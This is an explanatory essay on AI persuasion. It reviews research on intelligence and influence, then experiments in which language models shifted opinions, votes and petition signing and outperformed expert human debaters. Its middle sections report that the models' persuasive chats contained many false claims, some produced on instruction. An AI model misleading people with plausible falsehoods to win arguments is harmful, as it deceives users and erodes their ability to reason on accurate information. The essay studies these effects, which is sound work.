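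Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, measured both parts in an experiment with 130 people in Switzerland:

1. The researchers put people in pairs of the same sex and similar age, and made one a recruiter and the other a job candidate.
2. Each pair had 30 minutes to agree on eight issues, such as salary, holidays and moving expenses. Each person had a private table of how many points every option was worth to them.
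3. On two issues, one side's gain was the other's loss. On two more, both sides wanted the same thing. The other four mattered more to one side than to the other, so both could gain by giving way on what they cared about less.
4. The researchers paid people for their points, 19 Swiss francs on average, and compared the results with their scores on tests of intelligence and of recognising emotions.

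Intelligence was unrelated to the negotiation outcome. People who were better at recognising emotions reached deals with a higher total value, but their partners made the higher individual gains and also found them more likeable. This skill made negotiators more helpful rather than more exploitative. However, they also rated themselves as more cooperative, so they may have chosen to be generous, and an AI with the same skill might use it differently.

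With only 65 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of intelligence. Schlegel and colleagues say it was somewhat underpowered for effects below 0.25, which is about the size of the correlation for leadership. They also cite four earlier studies that found a small link between intelligence and the total value of a deal.

Some people are consistently better negotiators than others. Harvard's Program on Negotiation reports in *Conflict Management and Negotiation* that people perform at a similar level from one negotiation to the next. *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, from the same programme, describes how researchers can measure this. Nearly 150 business students negotiated in groups of four or five until everyone had faced everyone else in their group, each time in a different setting, such as a merger or a car purchase.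 But intelligence tests seem to capture little of people's negotiating skill. According to the earlier review, positive expectations and feeling comfortable with negotiation are among the strongest and most reliable predictors of success.

### How these correlations mislead

A correlation can look small because the people in a study are too alike. If we measured only professional basketball players, height would seem to matter little, since nearly all of them are tall. Researchers call this range restriction, and studies of managers suffer from it because people with very low test scores seldom become managers. The standard correction is

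corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where u is the spread of intelligence in the whole population divided by the spread in the sample. Raising 0.21 to 0.27 corresponds to a u of about 1.3, as if the IQs of the leaders had a standard deviation of 11.5 points instead of 15. That may be too large a correction for some groups. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested managers whose scores varied about 86% as widely as those of unselected people. With that spread, 0.21 would only rise to 0.24.

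Psychologists have recently become more cautious about such corrections. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, a society for workplace psychologists, describes a 2022 reanalysis that challenged a belief held for over fifty years, that cognitive ability predicts job performance better than anything else. The reanalysis used data from the twentieth century and put the corrected correlation at 0.31. Sackett and colleagues (2023) found only 0.22 in data from this century. These estimates are for job performance rather than leadership, but they are a reason to treat 0.27 as generous.

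A different problem is that raters may reward people for seeming clever. Leadership correlated more strongly with perceived intelligence than with test scores. But this can't have inflated the overall result much, because nearly 95% of the studies used written tests, according to the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004). Judge and colleagues also found that intelligence correlated equally well with ratings of leadership and with objective measures of it, so the gap found in sales between ratings and results doesn't seem to extend to leadership.

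Status and education make it hard to say why intelligence and influence are correlated. Intelligent people tend to stay longer in education and get better jobs, and others listen to a hospital consultant partly because she is a consultant. That part of her influence comes from her position, which an AI wouldn't have unless somebody gave it one or it pretended to have one. Statistically removing the effect of education doesn't fully solve this, because if intelligence helped her to qualify and the qualification makes patients trust her, the correction would hide a real way in which intelligence brings influence.

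Leadership is also different from changing a particular person's mind. A good leader has to plan, solve problems and choose the right people, and intelligence could help with all of these even if it did nothing for persuasion. Among American presidents, for example, Antonakis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of performance, but they also report that the brightest presidents won office by the narrowest margins. The estimates cover only 41 presidents, and people may credit successful presidents with more intelligence than they had. But if the pattern is real, intelligence helped presidents govern more than it helped them win votes.

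Tests of manipulative personality mostly measure how willing people are to exploit others, not whether they succeed, so they don't fill this gap. Even if intelligent people were no more inclined to manipulate than anyone else, they might still be better at it when they tried.

### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

A single correlation also describes the relationship well only if each extra IQ point helps by the same amount. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that beyond a certain point, more intelligence makes a leader less influential. His theory is mainly that people can't follow the reasoning of someone far more intelligent than they are, and that people more intelligent than the leader will criticise the leader.

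Suppose a leader is z standard deviations above the group's average intelligence. Simonton assumed that the leader can win over people who are less intelligent, but by no more than one standard deviation. Their share of the group is Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1), where Φ again means the share of a bell curve below a given point. The critics are everyone above the leader, a share of 1 − Φ(z). The leader's influence depends on the difference:

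followers − critics = 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1

The share of followers minus the share of critics is highest when the leader's z-score is ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. In a group with an average IQ of 100, the ideal leader has an IQ of about 118, with 31% of the group as followers and 12% as critics. A leader with an IQ of 145 has almost no critics but also very few followers, because only 2% of the group are close enough in intelligence to understand the leader.

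Antonakis and colleagues tested this on middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. They had leadership ratings for 379 managers and scores on a 12-minute intelligence test for 171 of them. About eight people rated each manager anonymously, mostly subordinates but also some colleagues and superiors. The companies' personnel departments supplied the raters' names so that managers couldn't pick their friends. The analysis controlled for personality, age, sex, company, country and year.

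The researchers expected managers' ratings to peak at an IQ of 124, 18 points above their estimate of 106 for the average subordinate. Ratings peaked at about 120 and then fell, and the difference from the prediction was small enough to be due to chance. The pattern held for eight of the ten effective leadership styles they measured, and for how satisfied people were with the manager and how effective they thought the manager was. The researchers also predicted that ineffective styles would show the opposite pattern, but they did not.

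There is better evidence that the benefit of intelligence levels off than that it turns into a disadvantage. The test scores roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that only about 38 of the 171 managers were above the peak and about ten had an IQ above 130, so the shape of the curve at the top depends on very few people. The researchers also fitted a type of curve that has to bend downwards somewhere if it levels off at all, but ratings that rise and then stay flat would also fit the idea of diminishing returns. They call for larger samples before anyone draws definite conclusions.

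The ratings don't measure how well the managers performed. Antonakis and colleagues warn against concluding that high intelligence doesn't matter for leadership, and they expect the peak to be much higher for chief executives, whose work depends more on solving problems. *Great man or great myth*, a review of leaders' traits, likewise found that the link between personal differences and effective leadership depends on the leader's level, the type of organisation and how researchers measure those differences and effectiveness.

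### Whether an AI could stay intelligible

Simonton's theory assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say, so it may not show that a superintelligence would struggle to influence people far less intelligent than itself. A manager who simplified might seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. An AI can avoid this problem in private chats by writing a plain version for one person and a technical version for another, since neither needs to see the other's.

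If a speaker can bridge a gap of c standard deviations instead of one, the most effective level of intelligence is c/2 + ln 2/c standard deviations above the group's mean.

| Widest gap the speaker can bridge | Most effective IQ | Followers minus critics at that IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 118 | 19% of the group |
| 30 points | 120 | 57% |
| 45 points | 126 | 81% |
| Any gap | No peak | Approaches 100% |

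An AI that could make itself clear to anyone would avoid the decline entirely, as Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge for human leaders, but it would still face diminishing returns. Someone of average intelligence is ahead of 50% of the group, someone one standard deviation higher is ahead of 84%, and someone two standard deviations higher is ahead of 98%, which leaves very few people to overtake. Also, a "follower" in this model only accepts the speaker as a leader and would not necessarily do anything the speaker asks.

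Clear language also might not be enough. The study didn't record how the managers spoke, so the highest scorers may have lost support for another reason. Simonton also suggested that very intelligent leaders can seem aloof and unlike the rest of the group. Simpler sentences may not fix that, especially if people know they are talking to a machine.

Some arguments get weaker when they are simplified. If an AI's case for an unpopular policy rests on thousands of observations, a two-minute summary may be easy to follow but impossible to check. The AI's better reasoning then helps it persuade only listeners who already trust it.

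### Extending the line beyond people

A correlation of 0.27 lets us make a naive forecast. If the relationship is a straight line and we measure both quantities in standard deviations, then

expected leadership = 0.27 × intelligence

Someone with an IQ of 160, which is 4 standard deviations above the mean, should on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in leadership (0.27 × 4 = 1.08). This would put them ahead of about 86% of people, which is well above average but not superhuman. Individuals would vary widely. About 95% of people with an IQ of 160 would fall between 0.8 standard deviations below the mean and 3.0 above it, so quite a few would be worse leaders than the average person.

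The data on managers from Antonakis and colleagues lead to a very different forecast. If we extend their curve to an IQ of 160, a person with that score would be roughly two standard deviations worse as a leader than a manager of average intelligence for the group. Both forecasts go beyond the evidence. The highest score in the group was equivalent to an IQ of about 146, and only about one person in 32,000 would reach 160 on a bell curve. One method predicts a very good leader and the other a terrible one, and we would have to trust one of them much further beyond the data to say anything about a superintelligence.

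IQ scores describe where a person stands among other people. On a bell curve, only about one person alive would be more than 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, so it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to be 50 above it. Multiplying 50 by 0.27 gives 13.5 standard deviations of leadership, but no human has ever been near that level, so we can't say what such a leader could do.

People who doubt superhuman persuasion can say that beyond some point, extra intelligence probably adds less and less influence, because listeners can only take in so much and often have good reasons to refuse. This is plausible, but the data don't show where that point is. Those who expect superhuman persuasion can reply that the gains might grow instead, because a sufficiently intelligent system might be able to do things that no human can, such as predicting how a particular stranger will respond to each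 of a thousand possible sentences. If so, data on people couldn't be used to predict how persuasive the system would be.

They can also argue that range restriction affects the whole human species. Everybody in these studies had a human brain and could hold a conversation, so their differences in intelligence may be tiny compared with the difference between a person and a superintelligence. Under the correction formula, if intelligence varied ten times as widely and the same linear relationship held, the correlation would rise from 0.27 to 0.94. A weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with a very large effect of intelligence across a wider range of minds. But the calculation assumes that this relationship continues beyond the human range, which is what is in dispute.

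An AI would also differ from an intelligent human in throughput and patience, which IQ tests don't measure. Studies of people can't separate these advantages from intelligence, but experimenters can compare larger and smaller language models directly.

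## How far conversations with AI move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest comparison of this kind. It reports three preregistered experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments used the standard design, with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

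On average, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 percentage points towards the side the AI argued for. People who disagreed with that side at the start moved 15.2 points. A study that recruits only people who disagree will therefore make the same AI look about 60% more persuasive, partly because they have more room to move on the scale.

Reading a short message produces much of this effect. Some participants only read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) more than reading its message, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52%) more, so the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation in the United States, but that study was smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points.

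A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The earlier formula for a fading gain gives a rough estimate of the combined effect of repeated conversations. If each monthly conversation adds 9.4 points and 60% of the total gain fades before the next one, the gain levels off at 9.4/0.6, or about 16 points. The true limit could be lower, because a second conversation may add less than the first, or higher, because what remains after the first month may last much longer.

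### What makes a model more persuasive

Language models go through two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of text, and researchers measure the scale of this stage by its compute, the number of calculations it takes. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, for example by teaching it to hold a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that differed in pre-training compute and in post-training, and also varied the instructions and personal information the models received.

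| Change | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much pre-training compute | 1.6 pp |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 pp |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, in openly available models | 2.3 pp |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, in AI companies' own finished models | 0.6 pp |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 pp |
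| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 pp |

The gain from compute is estimated by fitting a straight line to the results of models whose compute varied more than 10,000-fold. Every tenfold increase in compute adds 1.6 points, so each further point takes more compute than the last. At this rate, raising the average effect from 9.4 points to 20 by scale alone would take nearly five million times as much compute. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) had already reported diminishing returns for single written messages.

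This is good evidence against the idea that models will become overwhelmingly persuasive just by getting bigger. It is weaker evidence about the effect of raw capability, because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Post-training can make a model much better at reasoning or mathematics, so two models with the same compute may differ greatly in ability. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equal in scale, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the line predicts from 100 times as much compute. The newer version also moved people more (11.8 points) than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), both of which probably took far more compute.

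Among models that companies had post-trained by their own undisclosed methods, the gain in persuasion per tenfold increase in compute was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. This is consistent with both no benefit from scale and the benefit found across all models. To learn whether more capable models are more persuasive, researchers would need to compare persuasive effects with scores on tests of general ability.

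Choosing among candidate replies is a small, real version of the search for the best message discussed earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and the program chose one. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The companies' models gained less, perhaps because their replies varied less, which corresponds to a small standard deviation in the earlier formula. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations hardly helped.

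Such training could probably produce larger gains. The program chose only among replies that followed the same strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect it would do better if it could also choose between strategies.

### Many facts, some of them false

Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than seven alternatives, including telling it to use stories or describe what other people think. Simply telling the model to be persuasive worked better than two techniques that human campaigners use: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length.

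Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between experimental conditions. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts. Few people could type that many relevant facts in nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues inferred that AI could out-persuade even elite humans, and in 2026 they reported that it did.

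Many of the claims were wrong. An AI with web search rated 466,769 of them and counted 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. But the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 points less accurate than the older version. To estimate the effect of combining the most persuasive features, Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would work best. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among initial opponents, and about 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate.

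The false claims may not be what persuaded people, because a model that produces more claims may run out of true ones. To test whether false claims persuade, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, and it was no more persuasive. However, the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected an effect. Better evidence is that conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

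An earlier study suggests that true facts can be enough to change people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory explained it to GPT-4 Turbo, which then argued against their specific evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's checked claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

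This result raised expectations of AI persuasion because psychologists had thought conspiracy beliefs meet deep needs and resist evidence. But a fall of 20% takes a rating of 80 down to 64, which still indicates belief. The psychologist Robbie Sutton notes in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory afterwards. The AI was also arguing for the truth, so Mercier's view that people reject bad arguments more readily than good ones would predict its success. We can't assume that an AI could talk people into a conspiracy theory as easily as out of one.

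The study's data have also needed correction. Phelan announced in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that *Science* was evaluating a corrected analysis, because the published data contained stray rows and the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the paper described. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data on 2,094 people and still reported a reduction of about 20%, so the main result seems to hold by their own account.

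### What the AI knows about its target

A well-known experiment seemed to show that personal information makes AI much more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, assigned people to debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents basic personal data about the participant. When GPT-4 with personal data and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The paper also reports this as an 81.2% increase in the odds of higher agreement, which sounds larger but is the same result (64.4/35.6 ≈ 1.81). Neither figure is the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed.

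The opponent in this comparison is an AI instead of a human and also has personal data, so measuring the value of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The paper originally reported a significant difference (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a recalculated P value of 0.07, with an interval from a 3% reduction in the odds to a 128% increase. The experiment is therefore compatible with both no benefit from personal data and a very large one.

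Other studies conflict on whether personalisation helps. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personality, politics or moral values were effective in advertising, politics and health. On political issues, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference between tailored and generic messages from GPT-4, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage to tailoring either.

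The *Science* study had enough people to detect a small effect. It tested three ways of using personal information and found an average gain of 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6. None of the three added more than a point. Most experiments could not have distinguished a gain of 0.4 points from zero. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing two groups of 150 people gives an interval that extends 5.7 points either way, over ten times the gain.

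In the evidence so far, giving a model a profile of the person adds little to its persuasiveness on a political issue. The profiles in the *Science* study contained people's first ratings, their written reasons and, in two of the experiments, facts such as age, education and party. Models without a profile could still learn from what people wrote during the conversation, which may be why having one made so little difference. An AI that had read years of someone's private messages would know far more, and these experiments don't show how much that would help.

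### Parity on average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, AI would be ahead by half a point, with an interval from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments that also found no difference in attitudes or behaviour, although AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

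Although the average difference is near zero, AI seems to be more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, found that AI was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to succeed. Hölbling and colleagues cite other studies in which AI was no more persuasive than human communicators.

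Three factors could explain why results vary between studies: the AI model, the subject, and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. None of these made a significant difference by itself. An analysis combining all three accounted for 82% of the variation, and in it conversations favoured AI much more than single messages did. But Hölbling and colleagues warn that this may be overfitting, which happens when a statistical model has so many adjustable parts that it fits chance patterns. The combined analysis estimated six quantities from 12 comparisons. It also implied that the old GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

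We can't separate these explanations using the seven studies, because the models were mostly tested in different formats. Every comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used a single message, and every comparison with Anthropic's Claude used a conversation. Researchers tested GPT-4 in both formats, but the conversations were about politics and the single messages were about health. If GPT-4 did better in the conversations, we couldn't tell whether the format or the subject was responsible. The studies also measured different things. In one, people rated how effective a message seemed, while in another, researchers counted how often people followed the persuader's advice in a quiz.

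Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons used models from the GPT-3 family. Their result is a fair summary of early research on a mixture of old models and short messages, but it doesn't show whether newer models in conversation are still only as persuasive as humans.

### Voters in three countries

The measured effect of an AI on people's opinions can depend on the comparison group, even when the AI, the issue and the participants stay the same. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could influence voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 5,800 people took part, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*. Participants knew that the AI would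 try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Each talked to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and in the American experiment the conversation lasted three rounds of messages.

| Candidate the AI argued for | Extra support compared with people whose AI argued for the rival |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris, US | 3.1 pp |
| Donald Trump, US | 2.2 pp |
| Mark Carney, Canada | 8.4 pp |
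| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 9.8 pp |
| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 9.5 pp |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 6.3 pp |

These points are shares of people who said they would vote for the candidate if the election were that day, not points on an agreement scale, so 8.4 points means about eight more people in every hundred. However, the figure compares two groups that heard opposite arguments, so it combines the votes one AI won for Carney with the votes the other took from him. Among people whose AI argued for Carney, his support rose by only 5.0 points during the conversation. The 8.4 points reasonably measure the difference between two rival campaigns, but they overstate the effect of one AI arguing unopposed.

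The same method had much less effect in the United States, probably because most Americans already had firm views on Trump. Lin and colleagues report that it still shifted candidate preference more than typical video advertisements do. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later. That is close to the result for GPT-4o in Britain.

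Poilievre gained 7.2 points from before the conversation to after it, but only 2.5 when the AI was told to avoid facts and evidence. This fits the British finding that facts persuade, but the instruction made no significant difference to votes for Carney or either Polish candidate.

In the American experiment, an AI that argued for a candidate mostly changed the preferences of the other side's supporters. It made the candidate's own supporters a little over two points more likely to say they would vote. Persuading an opponent and getting a supporter to act may therefore be different tasks.

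### Opinions and actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this difference with real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to get each person to sign a petition on a subject such as child poverty, asylum seekers' right to work or the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person submitted their name and email address on the petition's page.

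The AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used newer models. It also got people to give an extra 4.9% of their bonus, or about 8p each, to the organisation behind the petition. But support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment, which would be under 4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. Measuring only opinions would have made the AI's effect look very small.

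The researchers then asked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. By themselves, these correlations are weak evidence that opinions and actions are unrelated, because each experiment compared so few versions. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second.

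The results for facts and evidence are more convincing. In the first experiment, arguing with facts about the issue raised support for the petition nearly three times as much as other instructions did, but it produced no more signatures than they did. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and an AI that could combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. People in the conditions that changed opinions most were more likely to say they had learned a lot, but reported learning didn't predict signing.

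The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. This matches the pattern in the American election experiment and resembles the finding that hypnosis helps patients who already want to change. The AI mainly got sympathisers to do something easy that they hadn't got round to, so even a gain of 20 points is little evidence that it could make people act against their interests. The gain matters more for the sufficiency claim, because a political movement may benefit more from supporters who act than from opponents who become slightly less opposed.

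These results also limit what we can conclude from the larger study of opinions. If facts change opinions but don't produce action, the gains from compute and post-training may not carry over to action. The trend in opinions is therefore not a sound basis for forecasting how well future models will get people to donate, vote or break a rule.

All these experiments also provided an audience, but a persuader outside a study has to find one. Suppose a campaign offers 1,000 people a conversation that moves opinions by 10 points, and 50 accept. The average gain across all 1,000 is half a point. If 200 of them would read a short message that moves opinions by 7 points, the average gain is 1.4 points, nearly three times as much, even though the message moves each person who reads it less than the conversation would.

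## AI against expert human persuaders

Until 2026, it was unclear whether AI could out-persuade skilled persuaders with a strong reason to succeed. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 volunteers held 18,978 conversations. Clark called the results "definitive" when the paper came out in June under the title *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The revised version adds "in text-based dialogue" to the title. This limit matters because people type slowly while AI writes almost instantly, and the difference in speed seems to explain much of the result.

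### The persuaders and what they earned

The AI persuaders were six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the policy conversations, the researchers told each model to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier British experiments. Both sides argued for the same ten policies, such as allowing more immigrants even if this strains public services, or keeping the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money.

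Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four groups of people to compete with the AI:

- The random laypeople were 132 workers from the online panel Prolific. They had no time to prepare, and only the best tenth got a bonus, of £10.
- The tournament winners came from a contest among 1,154 such workers, who held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. The most persuasive advanced through four rounds, and 87 of the best went on to face the AI.
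- The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions they could argue best, and everyone else had to argue for the same ones.
- The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations in their career.

In each of the last three groups, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters could also earn money from each conversation, depending on how close they came to the AI's effect. They earned £15 for matching the AI, and the debaters averaged about £8.50.

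| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect compared with control | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
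| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 | The above, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, far more than any human group. The canvassers had far more experience and much higher pay than the tournament winners but did no better. Canvassers usually talk to people instead of typing, and these canvassers had no paid preparation or practice in the new format, so their expertise may not have carried over.

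The AI was ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who disagreed at the start and among people who knew less about the issue. In the first two experiments, volunteers who talked to a human were more likely to drop out before giving a final rating, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers checked this with a worst-case method that removes the most favourable results from the group with fewer dropouts, and the AI was still ahead.

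### Coaching the debaters

People have become better at board games after studying programs that beat the best human players. To test whether the same would happen with persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 came. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

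The debaters then wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims that someone could check. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Coaching may have helped somewhat, but even a 2.5-point gain would have left them well short of catching up.

Eight hours is not much training, so this is weak evidence about how good a human could become. But the debaters also couldn't copy the AI's main habit, which was making many claims. Their 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which implies that they went from roughly 3 claims to 4.6, while the AI made about 37.

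### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep the reply to about 51 words.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models were bad at keeping to a word limit. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

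target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already complete. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. To match the debaters' average by the end, the model has to average (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words in the rest, so the researchers ask for 45.

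These limits removed the AI's lead. The difference between the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The full-speed AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed-down version, although people talked to both for about the same number of turns.

Linch describes this experiment as adding help for the humans and handicaps for the AI until the two were equally persuasive. That is fair, and the limits on the AI were slightly tighter than the coached debaters' own pace, because coaching had lengthened their messages to about 61 words. But the slowed-down AI had more turns. Multiplying words by turns gives roughly 330 words per conversation for the AI and 290 for the coached debaters, so the two sides wrote similar amounts and had similar effects. At full speed, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation.

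### How much the number of facts explains

The slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across the human groups and AI models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. In this analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

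They also tested whether AI was still more persuasive than humans when both made the same number of claims. Excluding the slowed-down AI, AI led by 0.9 points, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Including it, humans led by 1.4 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

Volunteers' ratings of their partners are consistent with this. Slowing the AI down lowered ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much people learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 to 7 points, and people found it more human.

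But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The slowed-down AI made about two and a half times as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. If the relationship between claims and persuasion from 12 to 37 claims also held below 12, the extra claims should have added 3 to 4 points. The debaters may have used each fact better, or the amount of explanation may matter more than the number of facts. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the researchers changed the AI's speed and message length together, and the number of claims fell as a result.

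Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The researchers didn't assign accuracy at random, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of full-speed and slowed-down AI, but it fits the earlier British results.

### Volume or insight

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who takes a reassuring view of these findings. He sees no "sinister magic" in an AI that persuades people by giving them more facts, and he thinks this reflects well on human reason. If persuasion requires evidence, what people can be persuaded of ultimately depends on what someone can reasonably claim about the world.

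Stafford is right that nothing in these experiments resembles an exploit. If the AI had found phrases that work on people for reasons unrelated to their content, a 51-word limit would hardly have stopped it from using them. The models seem to have no deeper insight into people than a good debater has, or at least none that shows in short policy messages.

Mercier's optimism about evidence is harder to accept. If people respond to false claims as readily as to true ones, persuasion requires only something that looks like evidence, and an AI can produce that for almost any position. Few people can check 37 claims during a 15-minute chat. People may still reject claims that seem absurd, as he would expect, but many falsehoods seem plausible.

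Others can reply that writing at this volume is itself a superhuman ability. No debater can find and write 300 relevant words in a second, and nothing requires an AI to slow down in a real chat. We still call chess programs superhuman, even though they would lose if they could examine only as many positions as a grandmaster does. By this reasoning, slowing the AI down shows where its advantage comes from but doesn't make the advantage less real.

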